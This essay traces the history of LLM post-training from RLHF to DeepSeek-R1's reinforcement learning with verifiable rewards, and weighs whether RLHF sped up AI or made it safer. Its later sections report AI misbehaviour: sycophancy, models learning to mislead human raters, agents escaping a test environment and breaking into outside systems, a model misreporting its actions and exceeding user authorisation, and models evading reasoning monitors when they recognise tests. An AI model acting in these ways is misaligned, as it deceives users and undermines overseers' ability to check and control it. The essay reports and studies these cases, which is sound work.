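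The best-known use of this method is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The researchers trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to the base model. They left out supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. People's written solutions often omit the steps where they check their work or change their minds.

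R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. The researchers put every problem inside a short text describing a conversation in which an assistant first thinks and then answers. So R1-Zero too began as a base model prompted to act as an assistant. The researchers gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. They did not use a learned reward model for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

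The learning algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO normally needs a second large network to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO compares responses to the same problem instead. For each problem the model writes 16 responses, and each gets the score

A = (r − average of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, then, ignoring the reward for format, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

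R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and about 5.3 million responses in total, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT. The KL penalty was small, and the researchers replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how fast R1-Zero changed but did not tie it to the original base model.

### What DeepSeek's training achieved

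The main test was AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final figure without this method as 71.0%, which DeepSeek reported before revising its paper.

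R1-Zero's responses also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point it began to use "wait" much more often when going back over a solution. Nobody had given it examples of this behaviour during reinforcement learning. But the model mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was poor at writing and general questions.

The researchers therefore trained a second model, R1, in several stages. They first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Next, they did a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of reasoning and other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers R1, puts this round at about 800,000 examples. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with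 reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | Chat responses (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the first examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
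| R1, final | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The last stage hardly changed the AIME score but raised the chat score by about 25 points. This agrees with the GPT-4 result. Preference training mostly affected how the model answered, and its mathematical ability came from elsewhere.

The source of the mathematical ability is less clear. A jump from 15.6% to 77.9% looks like a new ability, and *DeepSeek-R1* presents it as reasoning that the model developed by itself. But the same paper says that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning". DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and the researchers say this let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In the table, a few thousand examples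 of reasoning were enough to bring R1 to 59.0%, which hints that the base model was already close to being able to reason this way.

### Counting attempts

A test with one attempt per problem can't separate the two explanations. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time and a model that can't solve it at all will both usually fail. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore gave models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k responses passes the check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

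pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2%, one attempt succeeds 2% of the time, ten attempts about 18%, a hundred about 87%, and 256 about 99%.

This can reverse the ranking of two models. On a test with two problems, for example, the base model might solve each in 2% of its attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

| | First problem, per attempt | Second problem, per attempt | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
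|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, but the base model can reach more of the problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR on mathematics. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every test with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The setup did not favour the base models, which had no worked examples in their prompts and often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. Results were similar for code and for problems with pictures, where the starting models had already been through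 some fine-tuning.

In one of the researchers' own training runs, accuracy with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. For two AIME problems, the researchers found that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions. Two problems are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the others.

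On this evidence, RLVR makes good solutions more frequent but loses some rare ones. It also doesn't bring out everything the base model can do. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each one, the trained model's score with one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard RLVR might stay within these limits. The model learns only from its own attempts, so when all 16 responses to a problem fail, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. The model therefore learns nothing from problems just beyond its reach, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

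Supervised fine-tuning can get around this if the examples come from a better model. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's solutions. It did much better than its base model, however many attempts the two were allowed. They concluded that imitation can give a model new ways of reasoning, which is close to the opposite of LIMA's hypothesis about fine-tuning. The conclusions differ because LIMA's examples were mainly meant to teach a style of response, while R1's contain long solutions to difficult problems.

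### Why the two sides measure different things

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. On that measure, the models trained with RLVR scored higher than their base models at every number of attempts, and the improvement appeared early in training.

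Yue and colleagues anticipated this problem and read some of the solutions themselves. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved on a set of primary-school sums. On AIME, they found one for 5 of 6 problems, compared with 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, and one good solution among hundreds of attempts doesn't show that most of the correct answers came from sound reasoning. But guessing can't explain the results on code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by accident. The objection therefore weakens the evidence from mathematics more than the evidence from programming.

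The result also depends on which problems are tested. Liu and colleagues, as cited in *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a review of both sides, argue that base models overtake RLVR-trained ones only in specialised areas that pre-training already covered thoroughly, and that RLVR can considerably expand what a model can solve in other areas. Yue and colleagues tested mostly mathematics and code, which developers include in pre-training in large amounts. *The Invisible Leash* sides mostly with Yue and colleagues, finding that the usual RLVR recipe preserves the base model's range of solutions more than it extends it. It adds that RLVR seems unlikely to produce advanced reasoning in a model such as GPT-2, so the base model must set some limit.

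The length and design of training may be another reason for the disagreement. One of the code models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400 with a much larger base model. When they increased the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32 in their own experiments, the trained model's range widened a little, but the base model still overtook it. They left open whether much more training would change the outcome. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that more training can change it if the training has outside structure, such as a curriculum that moves from easier problems to harder ones. A model that learns to solve the easier problems may then occasionally solve ones that used to earn it no reward.

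Other researchers lean toward elicitation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence from 2026 that RLVR mostly activates or rearranges abilities latent in the base model and adds little new knowledge.

The two sides also have different ideas of ability. With 256 attempts, a base model may produce a correct proof or answer, but a user who can't check the attempts can't tell which one is right. For that user, a model that is right the first time can do something the base model can't. Yue and colleagues accept this, since they use pass@k to study a model's limits rather than how useful it is. Where a program can check each attempt, as with code that has tests, the base model's extra range has some practical value.

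The evidence suggests that preference training and small sets of demonstrations bring out ability that pre-training supplied. It suggests the same of RLVR as applied to small open models in 2025, at least in mathematics and code. This may not hold for much larger training runs, and training a model to imitate a stronger one clearly adds ability.

### The recipe in 2026

In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes post-training as a multi-stage process in which developers apply supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR in various orders. He says preference training mainly shapes style but also improves ability to a lesser degree. These stages follow mid-training, a final period of next-token training on higher-quality data at the end of pre-training.

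The boundaries between the stages are not firm. OpenAI mixed part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with solutions, into GPT-4's pre-training data. Another developer might teach the same material in the third stage. Unless a developer publishes its data, the distinction between pre-training and later stages is therefore a poor guide to where an ability came from.

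Tools have become part of training too. R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek planned to add this because it thought reinforcement learning with tools would not be hard to set up. A model with tools writes a request, such as a search or code to run, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then continues, perhaps making many more requests before the check at the end. This repeated interaction is closer to the Atari games of 2017 than to InstructGPT's training, in which the model gave one response to each prompt. It may also matter for the dispute over new abilities, since Yue and colleagues suggested that RLVR had stayed within the base model's limits partly because the model never interacted with anything that could give it new experience.

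Reinforcement learning now uses a larger share of the computation, though few figures are public:

| Model | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 60 petaflop/s-days | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 2.8 million GPU-hours | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5% |

The comparison between the two rows is rough because they use different units, and a GPU-hour measures time on a chip rather than the number of calculations. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning for four weeks on 200 GPUs. That took about 134,000 GPU-hours, almost as many as DeepSeek used for R1. Lambert reports that by 2026 a single experiment on how to scale up reinforcement learning could take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours.

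None of these figures comes from a leading model of 2026. Starting with GPT-4, OpenAI stopped publishing how much computation it uses in training, citing competition and safety. Lambert says that reinforcement learning is taking a growing share of training computation in leading models, but he gives no percentage. He thinks this trend is evidence against his own elicitation theory, which he now expects to hold mainly for lighter post-training, such as adapting a model for a particular use.

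### A different job for reinforcement learning

Christiano and colleagues developed preference training for goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is for tasks where a program can check exactly whether the model has succeeded. Developers use it to get the model to solve more problems, rather than to find out what people want from an answer.

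The aim of reinforcement learning has changed since InstructGPT. The InstructGPT team used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and counted it a success when the resulting drop in test scores, known as the alignment tax, was small. DeepSeek used it to raise test scores. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read, performance fell slightly, and the team accepted the loss because people preferred the result.

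R1 still used preference training, but it played a small part. The final round of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps and used the reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400. The researchers kept this period short because longer training against a learned reward led the model to exploit it, the same over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues saw in summaries. The helpfulness preferences came from DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, rather than directly from people. V3 compared pairs of responses, and the team kept 66,000 pairs on which its preference was clear.

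The older method survives because checkable rewards don't suit every task. DeepSeek's researchers say that a reliable reward is hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on them remains an open problem. For those tasks they used human-written examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

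## Did preference training serve safety?

Preference training has become a smaller part of the recipe, but it is the part that came most directly out of safety research. People who worry about AI have criticised preference training on two independent grounds. Some say it sped up AI development by making language models worth selling. Others say it teaches models to look good to the people judging them, whether or not the models are safe.

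### A few days or a few months

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano argued that researchers need a basic solution like RLHF before they can study harder problems, and that providing one did little to speed up AI. He expected safety researchers to contribute little to AI capabilities by accident, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to make AI more capable. He also thought RLHF didn't yet matter much to companies' profits, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that someone else would have developed it by the time the difference mattered commercially. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

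Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was "very confused" to read this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's valuation and started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models, and recalled that people who thought the research was good for safety had mostly denied it.

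Christiano replied that three other things mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users, while earlier models were meant for software developers. It was also much easier for people to try, and most of them hadn't noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only on examples of good dialogue. Another commenter also credited the chat interface, which was free and easy to use.

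The two men came closer to agreeing once they compared numbers. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed at general AI much more directly than most AI spending.

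These figures estimate the effect of releasing a product, whereas Christiano's "few days" estimates the effect of one researcher's work in earlier years. Comparing them requires deciding how much of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF. Habryka put it at half or more, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought supervised training would have done almost as well, which would make RLHF responsible for very little. All of these numbers are guesses, as both men said.

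The dispute was about what the work had caused and what would have happened without it. There was little disagreement about what the researchers had intended, and Habryka himself described John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as motivated by safety.

### What made ChatGPT popular

Habryka's premise was too strong, because ChatGPT also had a newer base model than GPT-3 and OpenAI had trained it on conversations. Liam Fedus told Heaven that the conversational data had "a big positive impact". Schulman said in the same article that ChatGPT did not differ much from earlier models on standard tests of ability, but was more accessible and usable.

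Schulman gave a fuller explanation to Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI had tried ChatGPT on 30 or 40 friends and family, who "basically liked it", though no one raved. He thought it caught on because it was easier to use than models of similar quality. It may also have made things up just rarely enough to pass a threshold, and users then learned from one another what it could do. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, so he had no obvious reason to play down the training.

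The timing supports Christiano too. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers in January 2022 and released text-davinci-003, which did use RLHF, a few days before ChatGPT. Neither had nearly as much effect on the public as ChatGPT. If RLHF alone were enough to start a boom, one of those models should have started it. However, most people never came across them, and text-davinci-003 had only days to find an audience.

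If a model answers questions with more questions, a good interface won't make it useful, so some training was necessary. The useful comparison is between RLHF and training on demonstrations alone. For this, Christiano relied on the modest difference between text-davinci-002, which he described as supervised, and text-davinci-003. A commenter, citing OpenAI's documentation, said that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. If so, both models had learned from human judgements, and comparing them shows only what reinforcement learning added.

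Another commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a model largely on how well they can prevent bad ones. If so, the average quality of answers may be the wrong thing to compare. Habryka thought this view was supported by Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023 and that became notorious for its hostility to users. He believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". Someone else replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, and took this as a sign of poor training data. Habryka's claim about how Microsoft trained Sydney relied on another writer's guess, so the case is weak evidence either way.

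### What would have happened anyway

Habryka argued that before ChatGPT no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, some of whose staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had presented its own RLHF system, Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT. But Geoffrey Irving had moved there from OpenAI, and Habryka wanted examples that didn't trace back to the same people. Böhm and colleagues' 2019 summarisation research is closer to an independent example, although it used the pairwise formula from the 2017 experiments. Early adoption therefore owed a lot to one group and its papers, but this doesn't show how long others would have taken to come up with the idea themselves.

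A commenter who had worked on the research thought Schulman would soon have reached RLHF, or something as good, without the safety team, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Schulman might have done so, but by his own account he followed the safety team. He told Manke that after the team's work on summaries, around the time OpenAI finished training GPT-3, he "decided to jump on the bandwagon" because he saw potential in that research.

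Christiano also argued that the public would soon have discovered how capable language models were even without ChatGPT. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT, and it released GPT-4 less than four months later. On this view, ChatGPT brought that discovery forward by a few months at most.

ChatGPT was a large shock to the industry. Heaven wrote in March 2023 of "yet another gold rush around large language models", with companies and investors joining in worldwide. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Google's head of research had urged the company after GPT-3 to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but its leaders did not agree until ChatGPT led to a "code red". Google then merged its two main AI laboratories. Hao also reports that Meta's leaders had turned down their researchers' requests for similar resources, and that Chinese companies had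 treated large language models as one project among many. Meta and the Chinese companies changed course after ChatGPT. Hao concludes that no other company would have put such sums into scaling without OpenAI's example.

Her account supports Habryka's claim about a race, but she attributes the race to ChatGPT as a product, not to RLHF. Similarly, the commenter who had worked on the research thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm concerned their part in training large language models, not their work on RLHF. But the two are hard to separate completely. If Dario Amodei's wish for a model that people could give feedback on helped bring about GPT-2 and GPT-3, the plan to use RLHF had some influence on AI progress before anyone applied the method to a product.

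Christiano also argued that, even if RLHF did speed up AI progress, people would have underestimated AI for longer without it, and progress would have been more sudden once they realised their mistake. He would rather see the world reach transformative AI when training runs cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion, because spending would then have less room to grow suddenly. He also expected researchers to do most useful safety work when they have systems that are close to being dangerous. His argument is less persuasive if governments or researchers would have used a few extra months well.

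The early start also didn't pay off as quickly as the researchers had hoped. The same commenter, who was one of those researchers, said that methods building on RLHF, such as debate, mostly hadn't worked well with models as capable as GPT-3. The commenter had expected them to work with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. The researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models. This is a serious objection to the claim that basic solutions had to come first.

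### Where the method can fail

Whether RLHF makes models safe is a separate question from whether it sped up AI. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than a dozen ways RLHF can fail. They grouped the failures by whether they arise in the human raters, the reward model or the policy. They called a problem tractable if better RLHF could solve it and fundamental if it would take some other method, though they admitted that the distinction isn't sharp.

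| Source of the failure | A tractable problem | A fundamental problem |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Tired or hurried people make mistakes | People judge difficult work badly, and models can mislead them |
| Reward model | Testing a reward model is difficult and expensive | One score can't represent people who disagree |
| Policy | Users can trick the model into breaking its rules | The model can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards |

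Human raters sometimes can't see enough to judge a model's behavior correctly. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, raters watched a simulated robot hand on a flat screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked like a grasp from that angle. In another study, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed over half of the critical errors.

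Raters also work under conditions that make careful judgement difficult. In *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Karen Hao told *Scientific American* about Winnie, who did RLHF work through the platform Remotasks. Winnie never knew which company she was working for or when tasks would arrive. When Hao met her, she had been waiting months for one. When tasks did come, she would work for 22 hours straight to feed her children.

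**The reward model.** Comparisons contain less information than they seem to. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of action. Raters always see that A is worth 1 to them. They see that B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its value in the other 60% and think it is worth nothing. They therefore choose A in 60% of comparisons. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula gives B a score that differs from A's by

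r(B) − r(A) = log(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.41

Training then favours A, even though B would average 4 if it were worthless whenever the raters missed its value. The comparisons record how often people preferred B, but not by how much.

A single reward model treats disagreement between people as random error, so it learns the majority's view. Even a reward model that predicted every rater correctly would learn what people approve of, which may not be what benefits them.

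A model may learn the wrong goal even when its rewards are accurate. If two goals always go together in training, the model earns the same rewards whichever one it learns, and it may pursue the wrong one when the two require different actions. Reinforcement learning also narrows the range of a model's outputs, as it did with GPT-4's confidence in its exam answers.

The review shows more clearly how RLHF can fail than how often it does. As the researchers say, many of these problems aren't specific to RLHF, so the list doesn't show that another method would be safer. They recommended using RLHF as one of several protections with different weaknesses.

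Some of the review's concerns were already visible in ChatGPT. The review cites studies that found ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, though the cause was unclear. Schulman told Heaven that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and that OpenAI could have made better choices in collecting the training data. A more welcome surprise was that ChatGPT often began an answer by calling itself a language model trained by OpenAI. Jan Leike said nobody had explicitly put the phrase there, but raters gave it high marks. According to Sandhini Agarwal, ChatGPT also learned from people's preferences to refuse requests, although users could easily write prompts that got around the refusals.

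### Telling people what they want to hear

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested five chat assistants for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When users said that an answer seemed wrong and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another test, one assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27% when users mentioned a wrong answer that they thought might be right.

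To find out whether the training was responsible, the researchers looked at the comparisons Anthropic had collected from people. Agreement with the user's existing beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people had chosen. The researchers then gave Claude 2's reward model pairs of responses to people who believed something false. It scored a response that agreed with the false belief higher than a short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the mistake higher than agreement, but for the most difficult misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time.

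Human preferences therefore reward some sycophancy, but they aren't its only source. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and only some kinds of sycophancy became more common during reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues had also found it unclear how much of the problem RLHF causes.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

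Trials with a small number of users had gone well before the release. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the update. The problem here was that preference training had worked as designed and taught the model to produce what users approved of.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. On prompts designed to bring out sycophancy, the rate of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to below 6%. This supports the view that some failures are tractable, but the method only works for faults that the developer has already noticed and can measure.

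### Persuading people that wrong answers are right

People can notice flattery, but Irving and Christiano had worried in 2018 about answers that are wrong in ways people can't detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used a standard RLHF method to train models on two tasks with known correct answers, answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems. They then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct.

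After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. The models learned to support wrong answers about a passage with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and some passed the simple tests that people wrote to check them but were still incorrect. The models learned these behaviors from training for higher rewards, though the researchers had not trained them to deceive anyone.

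The models were small and the judges were short of time, so these figures don't measure how often commercial assistants mislead people. The pattern still matters because real raters are often short of time too, and developers normally have no list of correct answers to check the ratings against.

The experiment also bears on the dispute with Habryka. Critics had said that RLHF hides problems, and Christiano had replied that researchers could train a model with a weak judge and check its outputs with a stronger one. Wen and colleagues did roughly that, using hurried people as the weak judge and then checking the outputs against known answers. They confirmed a danger that safety researchers had predicted, which they could do because a working version of RLHF existed. Whether that knowledge outweighed RLHF's downsides depends on what developers did with it.

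### OpenAI's models in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was training models to carry out long tasks with tools, and these models failed in more serious ways than flattery. In July its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, tightened its security and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

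On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

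GPT-6.1 Astra was also more capable. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". This persistence made it more useful but also harder to control. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

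This could be the failure that Wen and colleagues found, on a larger scale, since a model that claims success will please anyone who can't check the claim. The same behaviour could also come from a program that rewards a model for finishing a task by any means, with no human judgement in the training. These models had a great deal of reinforcement learning of several kinds, and OpenAI said it still had to investigate what had gone wrong. The shelving shows that preference training, together with everything else OpenAI did, failed to prevent the deception, but not that RLHF caused it.

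It also shows that OpenAI had changed how it decided on releases. In 2025 it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, because users liked the model. In 2026 it held back a more capable model because of the model's behavior in tests.

On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this a goal and acknowledged that the same rigour would be difficult to achieve with AI. The proposal covers all reinforcement learning, including training with rewards that a program can check, so it isn't a judgment on human feedback in particular. But it treats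 training itself as a time when a model can do harm, whereas the early work on RLHF was mostly concerned with what a model would learn.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, isolates them from the rest of its network, and monitors their reasoning and actions. OpenAI uses these safeguards alongside training because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Casper and colleagues had recommended this layered approach three years earlier.

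The other layers have weaknesses too. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's next release had some of the same trouble with honest reporting. The system card for GPT-6.2, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes two models that did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. The larger one also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi expects tests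 to become more misleading as models improve, so takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. Sharma and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could show that Claude gave in to users. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its developers can no longer infer from a good score how it will treat people who don't know the answers.

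## Was the recipe meant to produce general intelligence?

OpenAI's Charter committed the company to trying to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). We can't infer the recipe's purpose from that mission alone, because a researcher who joins a company to help build AGI can still spend a year making its API easier to use.

There are three common accounts of what the recipe was meant to do, and its designers have supplied evidence for all of them. The first is that pre-training was meant to produce general ability and the later stages to shape behaviour. The second is that the whole recipe was a step in a programme to build general intelligence safely. The third and most modest is that OpenAI wanted to turn a text predictor into something people could use, and that talk of general intelligence came later.

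### Ability first, behaviour second

In May 2024 John Schulman, who then led post-training at OpenAI, said in Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that pre-training produces a base model that can take on many personas and write any kind of web page. He said post-training targets "a narrower range of behaviors", those of one helpful persona, and favours outputs that people like and find useful.

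He gave an example of how little data this can take. Early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have sent an email or called an Uber when they could do neither. His team added roughly 30 examples of the assistant explaining that it lacked an ability, and the model then acknowledged limits the examples didn't cover. Thirty examples can't have taught it much about the world, so they probably changed how it used what it had already learned.

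Dario Amodei gave a similar description later that year in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Fridman asked whether RLHF makes a model smarter or only makes it look smarter. Amodei said it does neither, but "bridges the gap between the human and the model". He compared a model without RLHF to a very clever person whom nobody can understand.

Both men spoke after ChatGPT's release and described what the stages do, which may differ from what anyone designed them to do. OpenAI had supported the same view in January 2022, when it claimed that its training "unlocked" GPT-3's abilities.

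But Amodei thought this division of labour reflected how laboratories were using the stages at the time, not a principle, and he expected it to change. He told Patel in 2023 that GPT-3 had seemed to him to grasp the essence of language, and that in 2020 he had wondered whether to give such a model as much reinforcement learning as pre-training instead of scaling it up further. If next-word prediction stopped working, he said, he would look to reinforcement learning for a replacement. His candidates included human feedback, Constitutional AI, debate and amplification, which he called both alignment methods and ways of training models. He also told Fridman that reinforcement learning could give models new skills, perhaps even when it used human feedback, although RLHF in 2024 mostly did not.

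### A step towards building it safely

The best evidence for the second account predates ChatGPT. In an August 2022 OpenAI statement, Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that they wanted an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. Their plan had three parts: training AI on human feedback, training it to help people evaluate other AI, and training it to do alignment research. They presented the plan as preparation for AGI.

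Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also discussed these questions on the podcast Clearer Thinking (2022) on 27 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The podcast introduced him as a co-founder of a company that aims to build AGI. The topics included how prediction relates to comprehension, and whether anything prevents AI from becoming steadily more powerful with more data and computing power.

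Amodei has since described the work of 2018 to 2020 as a single effort. He told Fridman that he and his collaborators pursued GPT-2, GPT-3, RLHF, debate, amplification and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) as a "combination of safety plus scaling". In Anthropic's published conversation among its founders, he called it an "intertwinement".

He traces the scaling half to a document he wrote called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he recalled in early 2026 in Patel's *Dario Amodei*. It argued that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven things:

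- the amount of computation
- the amount of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that keeps working at any scale
- two conditions that keep the numbers in the network stable

Amodei named next-token prediction and reinforcement learning as two such objectives, and counted RLHF as reinforcement learning with a more subjective reward. If these were in the original document, it outlined a way to reach general ability that covered every stage of the recipe except training on demonstrations. But he was working from memory, and his dates conflict. He dated the document to 2017 but also said that GPT-1 had just come out, and GPT-1 was released in June 2018. He may have added RLHF to the list in hindsight, and he said the document wasn't specifically about language models.

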